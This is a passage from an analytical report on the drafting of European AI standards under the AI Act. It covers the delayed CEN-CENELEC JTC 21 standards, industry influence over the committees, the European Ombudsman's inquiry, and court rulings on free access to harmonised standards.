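| prEN 18285 | Conformity assessment | Enquiry planned for February 2026; under development in July 2026 |
| prEN 18288 | Types of computer vision task | Apparently in enquiry in mid-2026 |

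In late 2025, prEN 18229 had two parts, one covering logging, transparency and human oversight and the other covering accuracy and robustness. By July 2026 the committee had split the first part into three, and ILNAS's list of main drafts included no general standard on accuracy and robustness. The list is selective, so the work may continue under another number. Until that work appears, the provider of a recruitment tool has no European draft to consult on what "appropriate" accuracy means.

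The small drafting groups don't seem to have saved much time. CEN and CENELEC adopted the October measures to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026, but missed that target for every requested standard except EN 18286, which was already on its way to enquiry. To finish the main standard sooner, the working group on risk management set aside contributions towards a catalogue of AI risks, and planned to return to them in 2026.

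### The law waited for the standards

The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026 to the uses in Annex III, such as recruitment, and a year later to AI in products covered by Annex I. In October 2025, Commission officials told EU lawmakers that they lacked the time and resources to write common specifications in place of the delayed standards (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU Commission not considering mandatory requirements despite AI standards delays*). A month later, the Commission proposed postponing the duties.

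The European Commission first proposed linking the start of the AI Act's high-risk obligations to the availability of standards and other support. The final law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, instead sets fixed dates: 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, a delay of 16 months, and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems, a delay of 12 months. It cites "the delayed preparation of standards" as one reason compliance had become more burdensome than expected. The other was that member states were late in setting up their authorities and assessment arrangements. According to the Future of Life Institute, the amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of the original dates.

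Fixed dates were the better choice. Many of the companies that would bear the new duties also send experts to JTC 21, and they would have had a reason to object to every draft if the law started only when the standards were ready. But the postponement still harms the people the Act protects. Rejected job applicants have to wait another 16 months for the high-risk rules to apply to recruitment software because a private committee was late with standards that providers were never obliged to use.

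The new timetable is also tight. prEN 18228 is forecast to come out on 30 March 2027. If that date holds and the Commission takes three months to cite the standard, as it did with EN 18286, providers will have about five months to apply it before the Annex III duties begin.

### Faster routes

NIST is trying to shorten the drafting stage with its "zero drafts" pilot, which gives a standards committee a text to start from. Neither of the two texts NIST had outlined by March 2026 appears to have been adopted as a standard by the end of that year.

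The pilot addresses the slowest stage, but a ready-made text helps only if it suits the committee's aims. JTC 21 chose not to adopt two finished international standards because the AI Act protects different interests. A zero draft on documenting datasets might avoid this problem, since people who disagree about acceptable risk can still agree on what the documentation should contain.

ISO and IEC also offer quicker types of document. A committee can approve a publicly available specification by simple majority, and a technical specification by a two-thirds vote of its participating members, without the full enquiry. An existing standard from another organisation can sometimes go straight to the enquiry vote. SC 42 has chosen technical specifications for some of its newest subjects, including red teaming and the risks of generative AI. Both specifications were still in development in late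 2025, three years after ChatGPT came out, so a shorter procedure doesn't guarantee a quick result.

CEN and CENELEC have a similar option, the technical specification, which needs one 12-week consultation and vote. A draft that fails to win enough support as a full standard can become a technical specification instead. But only a full European standard can be a harmonised standard, so a technical specification gives no presumption of conformity. Workshop agreements, which any group of interested organisations can write, are even quicker, but CEN and CENELEC exclude safety matters from them.

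### What goes out of date

AI models improved a great deal while JTC 21 was drafting. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimates the length of software task that a model can complete half the time, where length is the time a skilled person would take. Its estimate was about five minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released two months before the Commission's first request. At the time, it estimated a little over two hours for GPT-5, which was released in August 2025, shortly before the enquiry on EN 18286 opened. Later models can complete much longer tasks.

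Suppose a committee had decided in May 2023 to require extra controls for any model that could work unaided for an hour. No model met that threshold then, but all the leading models would have passed it by the time the draft went to enquiry. A clause that instead required providers to decide how to supervise long tasks, and to record their reasons, would not have needed revision.

The process clause stays current longer because it leaves more undecided. Definitions contain no numbers, but they can also become outdated quickly. When national bodies approved the generative AI amendment to ISO/IEC 22989 in late 2025, SC 42 was already planning another amendment, on AI agents.

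A committee could put the lasting duties in a full standard and the test methods and limits in a separate technical specification. CEN and CENELEC must review a technical specification at least every three years, compared with five for a full standard, and can approve a new edition with a single vote. Three years is still a long time for AI, and the limits would fall outside the presumption of conformity, so a provider that met them all might still have to persuade a regulator that they were strict enough.

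## Who writes the standards

NIST's own staff write its guidance, while SC 42 and JTC 21 depend on volunteers, many from companies that will have to apply the standards. Under the ordinary procedure, only a few people write most of a standard. CEN and CENELEC departed from this procedure in October 2025 by giving six late drafts to small groups of selected experts, and project leaders in JTC 21 objected.

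### From a national committee to a working group

Suppose a Swedish researcher who studies hiring discrimination wants to help draft an AI standard. She first joins SIS/TK 421, the AI committee of Sweden's standards body. Every participating country has a "mirror committee" like this one, which discusses international and European drafts and decides how the country will vote. The committee can then nominate her to one of JTC 21's five working groups, which write the drafts. There she speaks for herself, and the group's chair, called the convenor, decides when the members have reached consensus. Once the text goes to a vote, she can influence it only through the Swedish committee.

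Taking part requires money and a great deal of time. A former representative of the consumer organisation BEUC says in Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) that participants must pay the national body a membership fee before they can ask to join its delegation. Experts typically pay for their own travel and hotels too. An expert from a non-profit said it had taken nine months just to get access to the documents.

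A company can treat standards work as part of an employee's job, but a researcher usually has to fit it around teaching and publications, and a university may give little credit for it. In a presentation at Lund University, White and Larsson (2025) argued that academics should participate much more. The university's AI network has supported membership of the Swedish committee, and any Lund employee can use that membership to get involved. The EU also pays some experts through the StandICT.eu programme.

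### Where influence lies

Whoever supplies the first text has a large advantage. A working group often starts with an empty page and a call for contributions, according to Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standards work for a long time. Companies can offer their internal policies, and the closer the standard stays to those policies, the less compliance costs them. For example, the maker of a recruitment tool might propose its own bias test, which compares error rates for men and women but not for older and younger applicants. Anyone who wants to add age then has to persuade the group to change the existing draft.

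JTC 21's project list from late 2024 named editors for seven ISO/IEC standards, according to Corporate Europe Observatory. Six of the editors represented companies, including two from Microsoft and one from IBM. In January 2025, a vice president of Huawei's research arm chaired SC 42, and employees of Huawei, Fujitsu and NVIDIA convened some of its working groups.

Regular attendance gives members influence because so few people manage it. An officer on one national AI committee estimated that about twenty people follow the work and at most five write the standards. A national committee may list a hundred members, but the few who read every draft will largely decide what the others vote on.

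A multinational can also join the national body of each country where it has a branch. One experienced participant described seven people from different countries making very similar points, which looked like consensus until it emerged that "they all have the same line manager". Consultants make this harder to detect because they don't have to declare publicly which clients they represent.

Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three national delegations, including Ireland's. The head of a delegation must present the position its national committee agreed on, but usually has the time and standing to influence that position first. JTC 21 held its February 2024 plenary in Microsoft's Dublin office, and Amazon sponsored another in Turin that November. Asked about the Dublin meeting, the European Commission replied in its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) that national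 bodies take turns hosting and choose the venue, and that a university hosted the next plenary, in Bath. The venue probably affects a standard's text much less than an editor does.

### The count of January 2025

CEN and CENELEC don't publish a list of JTC 21's experts, and the committee's secretariat did not respond when Corporate Europe Observatory asked for one. The campaign group searched LinkedIn for variations of "JTC21", then added people whom others had described as members in posts and a few more from conference profiles and similar pages. It found 143 people.

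| Affiliation | People | Share of the sample |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

Companies and consultancies together made up 55%. More than half of the company representatives worked for European firms and nearly a quarter for American ones. Most European companies had a single representative, while Microsoft, IBM and Huawei had four each.

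The Commission, which could see the list of registered experts, put their number at more than 200, so the campaign group's sample included at most about 70% of them. The group also could not confirm every membership. Consultants, unlike labour inspectors or judges' advisers, have a commercial reason to advertise their role on LinkedIn, so their true share could be lower than 17%, although the group saw no reason to suspect a bias in who reports their membership online.

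The figures support the claim that business supplied most of the identified experts. They give less support to the study's stronger claim that "Big Tech" dominates the committee, because Microsoft, IBM, Amazon and Google together had about eleven current employees in the sample, or 8%. The claim of dominance depends on interviews about who speaks and who drafts, held with just over ten people active in the work, several of them anonymous. Their accounts are consistent and cover things a head count could not capture. But a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying chose the interviewees, and nobody outside the committee can check their accounts against its minutes.

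### Counts that seem to disagree

The few national committees that publish their membership have about the same share of industry members as JTC 21, or a larger one. Corporate Europe Observatory classified more than half of the French AI committee as industry, 18% as academics and researchers, and 4% as civil society. Over half of the British committee's 89 members also came from industry, and two came from civil society. In the Netherlands, 30 of the 52 listed members came from industry. These figures may matter more than those for JTC 21, because the national committees decide the votes.

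In January 2025 the European Commission acknowledged that "industry still represents the majority of participants" in JTC 21. About a year later, it told the Ombudsman that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. The newer figure came from a questionnaire that JTC 21's inclusiveness group sent out in March 2025. CEN and CENELEC keep the results on an internal platform, so the public cannot see how many experts answered.

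The committee may not have changed much between the two statements, which could differ because they count consultants differently. A self-employed consultant could reasonably tick "independent" even if most of her clients are technology companies. If every consultant in Corporate Europe Observatory's sample had done so, companies' share would have fallen from a majority to 38%, and the rest would have made up 62%.

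Neither count measures how much each person contributes. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) gives a larger total for JTC 21, more than 300 experts from over 20 countries, but a handful of them could still be writing the text.

The evidence on SC 42 is weaker. A 2004 study of ISO standards in general, which Corporate Europe Observatory cites, found that industry and consultants made up half of the participants and NGOs 3%, but it predates SC 42 by thirteen years. People who attend both committees told the campaign group that SC 42 is much less diverse than JTC 21.

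### Funded organisations without a vote

The EU's 2012 regulation on standardisation gives small businesses, consumers, workers and environmental interests a right to representation. The EU funds one organisation to represent each. The grants in the table are annual averages for all standards work, as reported by the European Commission. The number of groups comes from CEN's *2025 Report to the European Commission*.

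| Organisation | Interest | Average EU grant per year | CEN groups followed in 2025 | Role in JTC 21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Business Standards (SBS) | Small businesses | €1.65 million | 212 | Convenes the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment |
| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million | 215 | Has experts in every working group |
| ECOS | Environment | €833,000 | 236 | Mostly monitors the work |
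| ETUC | Workers | €366,000 | 58 | Leads the inclusiveness group |

These organisations can propose projects, join working groups and comment on drafts, but they have no vote. Since 2017 ANEC, ECOS and ETUC have also had the right to submit a formal opinion when a draft goes to enquiry or a vote, and SBS gained the same right in 2024. The committee has to consider the opinion and reply, particularly if it is unfavourable, but an unfavourable opinion does not stop a standard. CEN received 57 opinions across all subjects in 2025, 15 of them unfavourable.

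The Commission says EU funding mostly offsets the four organisations' costs. But if ANEC divided its grant evenly among the CEN groups it follows, each would get only about €6,400 a year. ETUC's representative said that handling her members' comments and attending the meetings was a full-time job. The four organisations also have no automatic right to attend ISO and IEC committees, where much of the early text originates. ETUC has liaison status with SC 42, but following both committees takes twice the resources.

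SBS convenes the working group that produced EN 18286 and is drafting the standard on acceptable risk, which makes it a real counterweight to the largest companies. It is a weaker safeguard for the public, because small firms also sell AI systems and have their own reasons to want light requirements. The Commission proposed in October 2026 to give smaller companies more representation in standards work (EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026)), but this would do little for members of the public such as job applicants.

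SBS and ETUC started JTC 21's inclusiveness group in January 2023. It meets monthly, with a chair from ETUC and more recently a co-chair from ANEC. Some industry representatives and Commission officials take part. The group helps publish the AI standards newsletter that ETUC hosts. The newsletter had about 500 subscribers when CEN and CENELEC described it to the Ombudsman. After the 2025 questionnaire, the group proposed measures to widen participation, but these too are on the internal platform. The group can advise the committee but cannot rewrite or block a draft.

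### The 2022 amendment

In December 2022 the EU amended the 2012 regulation to limit foreign companies' influence over standards that the Commission requests. Under the amendment, Regulation (EU) 2022/2480, only national standards bodies may accept or refuse a request, start the projects it needs, and adopt, revise or withdraw the resulting standards. The main target was ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, where companies are members and can vote directly. The Commission also left ETSI out of its AI request, reportedly because it thought American and Chinese companies had become dominant there.

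The change was smaller at CEN and CENELEC, where national bodies already cast the votes. Their main adjustment was to count votes from single-market countries separately, so that a body outside the single market, such as Britain's BSI, can't help defeat a requested standard that those countries approve.

The amendment regulates which organisations vote, but not who decides a national body's position. An American company with an office in Dublin can still join the Irish committee, and one of its employees can lead the Irish delegation.

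### Case 1974/2025 before the European Ombudsman

Corporate Europe Observatory asked the Commission in May 2025 for the affiliations of JTC 21's experts, and for the agendas and minutes of the working group drafting the standards on risk and quality management. On 16 July, before it had an answer, it complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. The Commission replied in August that it did not hold the documents.

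The campaign group relied on the *James Elliott* judgment in its complaint. It argued that the Commission must ensure that the people who write harmonised standards work openly and represent a fair balance of interests. It wanted rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups, under which the Commission would publish the experts' affiliations, consultants would name their clients, and the public could read the minutes and working documents.

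Teresa Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, opened an inquiry on 26 September 2025. She noted that the Commission had denied responsibility for how CEN and CENELEC work, which seemed hard to reconcile with the case law. She sent the Commission thirteen questions and asked to inspect several documents, including a list of JTC 21's members and their employers.

In its reply of 12 February 2026, the European Commission accepted a duty to monitor the process but rejected most of the proposed rules. It said the internal platform shows only which national body appointed an expert. The code of conduct also bars participants from revealing other participants' identities or employers when they use information from a meeting. The Commission argued that a standard becomes part of EU law only when the Official Journal cites it, so the Court's 2024 ruling on public access did not cover preparatory papers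 such as minutes and drafts. It added that releasing these papers would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC.

The commercial argument for confidentiality is fairly strong for a late draft, which a company might use instead of buying the finished standard. It is weak for a list of the drafters' employers, since few buyers would stop paying for a standard because they knew who wrote it.

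The Commission also objected that experts in its own groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest, and that the same rule in JTC 21 would exclude every company that provides AI systems, along with much of the committee's technical knowledge. This is a good argument against banning conflicts of interest, but the complaint also asked for disclosure, which would exclude nobody. On disclosure, the Commission said only that someone would have to assess the effect on CEN and CENELEC's business model.

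On 30 April 2026 Anjinho asked for her staff to meet the Commission's before 16 June. In her letter, the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), she welcomed the detailed reply but described transparency as unresolved. The Court had not decided whether the public interest could also require access to agendas, minutes and lists of participants. She asked what legal instruments the Commission could use to demand more openness, and how it would handle requests for such documents.

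European Ombudsman Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026, finding no maladministration. According to the summary in her office's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission has taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, meaningfully reviews each standard before approval, and has made efforts to involve civil society. She still encouraged the Commission to use the means at its disposal to make the standards bodies more transparent, and made a series of suggestions. Two days later, her office publicised the decision under the title *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

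The Commission can fairly cite the decision as evidence that it supervises the process properly, but not as a finding that JTC 21 is balanced, because the Ombudsman has authority only over EU institutions, not private bodies such as CEN. Her suggestions do not bind the Commission, so it and the standards bodies will still decide whether to make the experts' employers public.

### Whether participation changes the text

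Companies have a strong claim to take part. Their engineers know which tests work on a real system and what a requirement would cost. Without them, a committee might, for instance, require a recruitment tool to log data that it isn't designed to produce. Companies will also have to apply the standard. The Commission relies on both points when it defends industry's central role.

But a company's engineer has no more expertise than a trade unionist on how much error applicants should put up with, and the engineer's employer would benefit from a lenient standard.

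The best-documented dispute over influence is about the plan to use ISO/IEC 42001 as the European quality management standard. An expert active in both committees told Corporate Europe Observatory of a "big push" for it from the United States and large technology companies. A Microsoft employee had edited the standard in SC 42 and was also the editor for quality management in JTC 21. The disagreement delayed the start of work by more than a year, until the experts agreed to go through the text line by line and depart from it where the AI Act required. Some interviewees suspected that companies wanted the delay, but they offered no proof.

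The companies that wanted ISO/IEC 42001 lost the main argument, and JTC 21 had little reason to finish a text that the Commission would not cite. The Commission's power to decide which standards to cite probably checked industry more than the unfunded work of civil society experts did, although those experts say their participation in the working groups has improved protections for fundamental rights.

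The same expert claimed that lobbying had kept many ISO/IEC provisions as recommendations because "requirements cost industry a lot of money". If so, companies influenced the choice between "should" and "shall". But even without lobbying, standards meant for organisations of every size and country tend to contain more recommendations than requirements.

Corporate Europe Observatory's study doesn't trace any clause to a particular company's proposal. To do that, a researcher would need the successive drafts, the comments on them and the names of the commenters' employers. NIST's published comments allow part of that comparison, but CEN and CENELEC's rules restrict working documents to participating organisations. Even an expert with access to those documents sees a colleague's country but not necessarily who pays her.

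## Who may read the standards, and at what price

Anyone can read a finished standard, but they usually have to pay for it. ISO charges about 200 Swiss francs for a single-user PDF of ISO/IEC 42001 and rather less for ISO/IEC 23894, the shorter guidance on AI risk. ISO and IEC have offered the vocabulary, ISO/IEC 22989, as a free download, although national bodies also sell their own editions. CEN leaves the sale of EN 18286 to its national members, which set their own prices. A European standard can cost several times more in Germany or Britain than in Estonia.

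A provider that bought ISO/IEC 42001, ISO/IEC 23894 and EN 18286 would spend perhaps €400 to €600. If the ten main European standards still being drafted cost €150 each, they would add €1,500. That is little compared with the cost of an audit, but even €150 is a lot for a rejected job applicant who wants to check one clause.

NIST's documents, including the AI Risk Management Framework, are free to download. Works that federal employees write as part of their jobs have no copyright in the United States, so anyone there can copy the framework into a contract or publish it with critical notes.

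### What the money pays for

Standards bodies do not pay the experts who draft ISO and European standards. Sales of standards help pay the staff who run committees, edit and translate drafts, organise votes and maintain old standards. Standards bodies also earn money from membership fees, training and, in some cases, certification, and many receive public grants. How much they depend on sales varies by country.

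The price restricts who can interpret a standard. Suppose the maker of a recruitment tool advertises that it follows EN 18286, and a journalist suspects that the company never checks the tool for age bias after launch. She needs clause 9.4, on post-market monitoring, which is missing from the free sample of the draft. Without it, she can ask only whether the company breached the AI Act's general requirements, while the company's lawyers can cite the more detailed clause. A trade union that buys a copy can read the clause, but the licence normally forbids sharing the document with members.

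The public can sometimes read a draft for free but must pay for the final version. CEN reports that all its national members show draft national standards to anyone who asks, and that 31 of the 34 have an online platform for comments. Some members, including Germany's DIN, also let registered users read European drafts during the enquiry. But anyone who read only the October 2025 draft of EN 18286 would have missed the clauses that JTC 21 added later.

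### Four standards on toys and nickel

Two campaign groups challenged the European system in 2018. Public.Resource.Org, an American non-profit that puts legal texts online, and the Irish group Right to Know asked the Commission for four harmonised standards. Three of these dealt with chemicals in toys, including chemistry sets, and the fourth set out a test for nickel released from coated objects that touch the skin.

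They applied under Regulation 1049/2001, which gives the public a right to see documents that EU institutions hold. An institution must refuse if disclosure would harm someone's commercial interests, including intellectual property, unless there is an "overriding public interest" in disclosure. The Commission refused because CEN claimed copyright in the standards and the Commission saw no public interest that outweighed that claim. In July 2021 the EU's General Court upheld the refusal and accepted that the standards were original enough for copyright protection.

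The groups appealed, and on 5 March 2024 the Court of Justice annulled the Commission's refusal (*Public.Resource.Org*, C-588/21 P). It started from its earlier finding in *James Elliott* that harmonised standards are part of EU law. Alexandru Soroiu's *The Fall of The Great Paywall for EU Harmonised Standards* (Verfassungsblog, 2024) sets out the rest of the reasoning. The Commission requests and supervises the standards and decides whether to cite them. Companies are formally free to ignore a cited standard, but the alternatives can be so expensive that the standard becomes compulsory in practice. People affected by a product may also need the standard to check whether the product is lawful. The rule of law requires free access to EU law, so the Court found an overriding public interest in disclosure.

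The Court decided only that the Commission should have disclosed the four documents. It didn't examine the groups' argument that a text that forms part of the law can't be copyrighted, and it didn't order the EU to publish standards in full in the Official Journal. Both sides still claimed those points in their favour. Euronews (2024) reported that the groups' lawyers predicted "a full reset of the European Standardisation System", while CEN and CENELEC maintained that their copyright was intact.

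Soroiu argues that the Court's reasoning goes further than its order. If people must be able to find out their rights without extra burdens, and having to apply for each document is a burden, then the EU should publish the texts. He also thinks the ruling undermines the copyright, because a right that cannot prevent public access to the law has little value. *Harmonized Standards in the Public Domain*, a law article, takes nearly the opposite view. It treats the standards as private documents that the Commission happens to hold, and criticises the Court for stretching the idea of an overriding interest.

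The cautious reading on copyright fits the judgment better, because the Court declined a direct request to find that no copyright existed. Soroiu's case for publication is stronger, since a right to read the law is hard to reconcile with requiring every reader to apply for permission.

### What the Commission would show a reader of EN 18286

The standards bodies first provided limited access themselves. CEN and CENELEC agreed with the Commission that all 34 national members would put their editions of the relevant standards on read-only portals, according to Danish Standards' *Public access portal related to case C-588/21 P is now accessible*. Readers who want to copy the text still have to buy it. On the Swedish portal, SIS asks users to register and reserves all rights over text and data mining, according to its *Portal for read-only access to national adoptions of specific harmonized European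 standards*. IBF Solutions, which sells machine-safety software, points out that the portals opened with only the four standards from the court case.

For any other cited standard, a reader has to ask the Commission. The regulation gives the Commission 15 working days to answer, which it may extend by another 15. Alexander Schmalenberger applied on 20 November 2024 for a standard on excavator safety. He published the correspondence in *Access to EN 474-5:2006+A2:2012* (Schmalenberger, 2024). Officials told him that the 15 days would start only when he supplied a postal address. His request eventually succeeded.

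Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know applied to the European Commission for 15 standards on environmental management on 31 May 2024 and received a first answer on 13 November. The Commission offered them a link to a website where they could log in with an EU account and read the standards on screen, but not download, print or forward them. It said it held only the English cover and foreword of one standard, then found that it had the full text in German.

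The groups objected that the Commission had no power to attach conditions, and asked for ordinary files like those in which the EU publishes its laws. The European Commission (2025) refused in its final reply. It explained that CEN had supplied the files with watermarks and password protection, that the Commission did not know the password, and that the regulation does not oblige an institution to create a new document. It also relied on a provision that leaves copyright rules on reproduction intact.

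A request for EN 18286 should succeed, because the Commission assessed the standard before citing it and so should hold a complete copy. The journalist could then read clause 9.4 and see in Annex ZA which legal duties the standard is meant to cover. Technical standards often require the reader to obtain several others, but she would avoid this problem because EN 18286 has no normative references.

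However, she would have to take notes by hand. The Commission's notice warns readers against copying or sharing the text without the copyright holder's agreement. European copyright laws generally allow short quotations for criticism or reporting, so she could probably print the sentence her article depends on. A university would need permission to publish the whole standard with comments, and so would a union that wanted to give it to every workplace representative.

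The route covers only cited standards, so it excludes prEN 18228 (the draft on acceptable risk) and the European edition of ISO/IEC 42001.

| Text | Free access to the full document | Permitted use |
|---|---|---|
| NIST's AI Risk Management Framework | Download from NIST | Copying and republishing |
| EN 18286 | On request to the Commission | Reading on screen |
| prEN 18228 | Some national bodies' websites during consultation | Reading and commenting |
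| ISO/IEC 42001 | None, apart from definitions and sample pages on ISO's website | Reading the sample |

### ISO and IEC sue the Commission

Many European standards reproduce an ISO or IEC text, so the 2024 ruling also threatened ISO's and the IEC's sales. On 6 December 2024 the two organisations asked the General Court to annul the Commission's 27 September decision to release international standards on request. *International Electrotechnical Commission and ISO v Commission* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2025) summarises the case, T-631/24.

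ISO and IEC first argue that the 2024 judgment covered only harmonised European standards. They say the Commission should have examined separately whether any public interest justified releasing international standards, and whether releasing them would harm the EU's international relations. World Trade Organization agreements protect intellectual property and give ISO and IEC a central role in reducing barriers to trade. The two organisations say nobody expects them to do this work for free.

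ISO and IEC also say that the Commission took their property without fair compensation, contrary to the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. They object that it released the texts to anyone in the world, including people whom EU law does not bind, and that it never consulted them. The General Court does not appear to have ruled by the end of 2026.

The objection to worldwide access has some merit, because the regulation gives the right of access to EU citizens and to people or organisations based in the EU, and only permits institutions to extend it to others. But even if ISO and IEC won on every point, that would probably do little to restrict access to EN 18286. JTC 21 wrote that standard, and ISO's contribution consists mainly of definitions that the committee adapted.

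### Cigarettes and the cost of access

The Court of Justice of the European Union has since ruled directly on ISO standards, in a case about cigarette emissions. An EU directive limits the tar, nicotine and carbon monoxide that cigarettes may emit, and requires laboratories to measure them by ISO methods that the EU never published. A Dutch foundation that campaigns against smoking among young people wanted the Dutch product safety authority to enforce the limits using a different method. A Rotterdam court agreed that the ISO method was inadequate because it does not take enough account of smokers blocking part of the filter when they hold a cigarette, according to the Court of Justice's press release *Harmful substances emitted by filter cigarettes* (2026).

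On 21 April 2026, the Grand Chamber of the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *Nederlandse Voedsel- en Warenautoriteit and Others* (C-155/24) that the ISO standards named in the directive must be freely accessible under a system that is "general, effective, without charge and non-discriminatory". It also ruled that someone who has had access to the official text cannot demand a different measurement method merely because the EU did not publish the standard. The foundation had seen the ISO methods, so it could not use its own.

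According to the reasoning summarized in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Monthly case law digest April 2026* (2026), the public interest in disclosure must prevail over the standards body's intellectual property when someone with a legally protected interest asks for such a standard. Under the same reasoning, the EU has to pay for access where it imposes obligations through these standards to protect individuals.

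This weakens ISO and IEC's argument that international standards deserve separate treatment, at least for standards that EU law makes mandatory. It helps their claim for compensation, although the Court did not say how to calculate the cost or whether it includes lost sales.

CEN and CENELEC (2026) welcomed the judgment as confirmation of their current approach, and noted that the Court had again not addressed whether copyright exists. They have a fair argument that access on request is enough, since the Court discussed the guarantee in the context of such requests. IBF Solutions' *New ruling in the case of ‘Free access to harmonised standards’* reports that the two bodies see no immediate duty to publish the standards in the Official Journal. The Commission's procedure is harder to describe as "general" and "effective", because readers must apply for documents individually and one application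 took more than five months.

The judgment does not require public access to ISO/IEC 42001, because no EU law makes that standard mandatory. Even if a hospital's contract requires its supplier to follow every clause of the standard, the hospital's patients have no right to read it.

The foundation's defeat also shows the limits of access. If EU law prescribed a bias test that compared only men and women, a group representing older applicants could read the test but could not replace it with a better one. But the AI Act's presumption of conformity is rebuttable, so the group could present its own figures on age and argue that the tool breaches Article 15.

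### Standards inside American law

American federal agencies often make a private standard binding by naming it in a regulation, a practice called incorporation by reference. They do not have to print the text as long as it is "reasonably available" to the people it affects, which in practice can mean a visit to a government office, a read-only website or a purchase.

The non-profit Public.Resource.Org bought standards that had been incorporated into law, scanned them and put them online. ASTM, which writes standards for materials and products, and two other standards bodies sued the non-profit in 2013. In September 2023 a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held that posting the standards non-commercially was fair use, an exception to copyright (*American Society for Testing and Materials v. Public.Resource.Org*). The court left the copyright in place, so the decision protects the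 non-profit's free library but not necessarily a company that sells copies.

In the United States, third parties therefore have a court-approved way to publish the text, which Europe lacks. This would help American readers little with ISO/IEC 42001, because no federal regulation appears to incorporate it.

### Who should pay instead

The standards bodies' objection to free publication is reasonable. If nobody buys the texts, somebody else has to pay the staff, or the bodies will produce fewer standards and take longer to do it. Kanevskaia, whom Soroiu cites, warns that the bodies may lose the incentive to write texts that enter the public domain without adequate compensation. IBF Solutions also warns that European standards could diverge from ISO's if the international bodies stop sharing their texts.

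The evidence for the size of the loss is weaker. In the American case, the standards bodies could not quantify their lost sales, although their texts had been online for years. Companies may well keep buying official copies because they want updates, a searchable file and a licence for their whole staff. But the American court was considering scans posted by one non-profit, and official publication alongside the law would compete more directly with sales.

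Read-only access already exists and protects sales best, but it serves people who want to look something up better than people who want to argue about it in public. The Commission could improve it at little cost by putting every cited standard on an open page, so that readers don't have to apply individually. Rules it proposed in 2026 may change the procedure anyway.

Another option is to pay the standards bodies to publish. Johansen's *When the technical meets the political* reposts an academic's argument that the Commission could bear the cost as part of a wider reform. Soroiu reports the counterargument that buying out the rights to every cited standard could be ruinously expensive, because there are thousands of these standards and many contain ISO or IEC text. The bill for the AI Act would be much smaller. As an invented but not unreasonable example, if national bodies expected to sell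 5,000 copies of EN 18286 at €150 each, compensation would be €750,000, less than half of what the EU gives Small Business Standards in an average year.

ETSI, the European telecommunications body, lets anyone download its standards for free. Its members' fees pay for much of the work, and those members include the large companies whose votes the EU restricted in 2022. Replacing sales with company fees would therefore make standards easier to obtain but give industry more influence over their content. Public funding avoids this tradeoff, and the case for it is strongest where a standard helps decide how much discrimination or danger people must accept. EN 18286 and the AI Act standards that follow it could appear in full beside the Commission's citation, while standards for products such as excavators remained on sale.

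## Who can review, correct or replace a standard

A lawyer for a rejected job applicant may find a fault in EN 18286, but someone else has to correct the text or remove its legal effect. In the EU, the Commission, governments, Parliament and the courts have some power to do this. At SC 42, national bodies have to vote for a correction, while NIST can change its own documents.

### The case against delegation

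*Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) set out the main objection while the Act was still a proposal. It argued that standards committees would do much of the real rule-making because the Act's own requirements were so general. Providers could interpret those requirements themselves, but following a standard would be cheaper and safer. The committees had little experience with fundamental rights, and the European Parliament had no binding veto over what they wrote. On this view, private bodies would decide matters that belong to elected bodies, such as how much unfairness to tolerate in recruitment software.

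The argument also has a constitutional version, based on *Meroni* (1958), in which the Court of Justice held that a European institution may give an outside body clearly defined executive tasks but not wide discretion over policy. Choosing how to measure an error rate is arguably an executive task, but deciding how much that rate may differ between age groups looks more like policy. The Commission can answer that a standard has no legal effect until the Commission cites it. The Court reasoned similarly in *James Elliott*, but that case concerned crushed stone, and the Court doesn't appear to have applied *Meroni* to a standard that affects people's rights.

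Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Three pathways for standardisation and ethical disclosure by default under the European Union Artificial Intelligence Act*, expected a different problem, over who answers hard questions about fairness. A committee could answer them without a democratic mandate, or it could write down only what people already agree on and leave developers to answer them.

This is roughly what JTC 21 has done in prEN 18228, which leaves each provider to set its own criteria for acceptable risk. The committee has passed the political decision to companies, which is arguably worse than making it, because a committee at least has to consult the public. Laux and his co-authors want standards to require developers to test their systems and publish the results, so that affected people could challenge the choices. A trade union could then compare the age gaps of competing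 recruitment tools, though it would still need a law or a contract to force a company to reduce one.

Critics have since challenged the standard-setting process itself. In 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory commissioned a legal paper which, according to the European Commission's summary, argued that standard-setting must follow the rule-of-law principles in the EU's treaty and Charter, including rights to participate. *For a standardisation governance act* (2024), a paper by the consumer organisation BEUC, calls the system "ill-equipped" for risks such as those that AI poses to consumers. Alejandro Moledo del Río of the European Disability Forum went further at a hearing in March 2026. He argued that the EU should not outsource the standards it requests at all, according to *Revision of the EU Standardisation Framework* (2026), a summary by the EESC, the EU's advisory committee of employers,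 unions and civil society. He wanted an accountable body with balanced representation to develop the standards, and gave as an example the US Access Board, a federal agency that writes accessibility standards.

### Voluntary use and technical expertise

Harmonised standards are voluntary, as defenders of the system point out. CEN and CENELEC's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* explains that manufacturers may show compliance with the law in other ways. But the provider makes that choice, and a job applicant cannot opt out of the standard that an employer's software supplier follows, even though the presumption of conformity makes it harder for a regulator to act on her complaint.

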